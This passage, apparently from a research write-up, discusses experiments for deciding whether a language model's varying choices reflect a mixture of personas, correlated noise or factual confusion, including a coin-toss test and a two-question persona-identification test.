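Sweetening alone can't distinguish factual confusion from a persona mixture, and the coin toss can't distinguish noise from indifference. The strongest evidence for the persona reading would be success on both the two-question test and the coin toss, with the personas' utilities measured beforehand, because no other explanation in the table predicts either result.

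A defender of the persona reading can explain away any single failure, for example by saying that the experimenter prompted the wrong characters or that one letter revealed too little about the speaker. A convincing refutation would need three results from the same model. First, the measured personas would predict hidden pairs no better when drawn one at a time than when blended into one utility. Second, the model would identify a prompted persona from a short answer, yet its own answers to disputed questions would match no more often than independent answers do, across many pairs of questions and at least several hundred conversations. Third, the model would choose Q half the time when the alternative is a coin toss that every measured persona prefers to Q.

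Experiments of this kind could not refute a version of the persona reading in which the model draws a new persona for each answer, from characters that nobody has thought to prompt. That version can fit any choice rates that correlated noise can fit, so calling the source of the variation "personas" would add nothing to the predictions.
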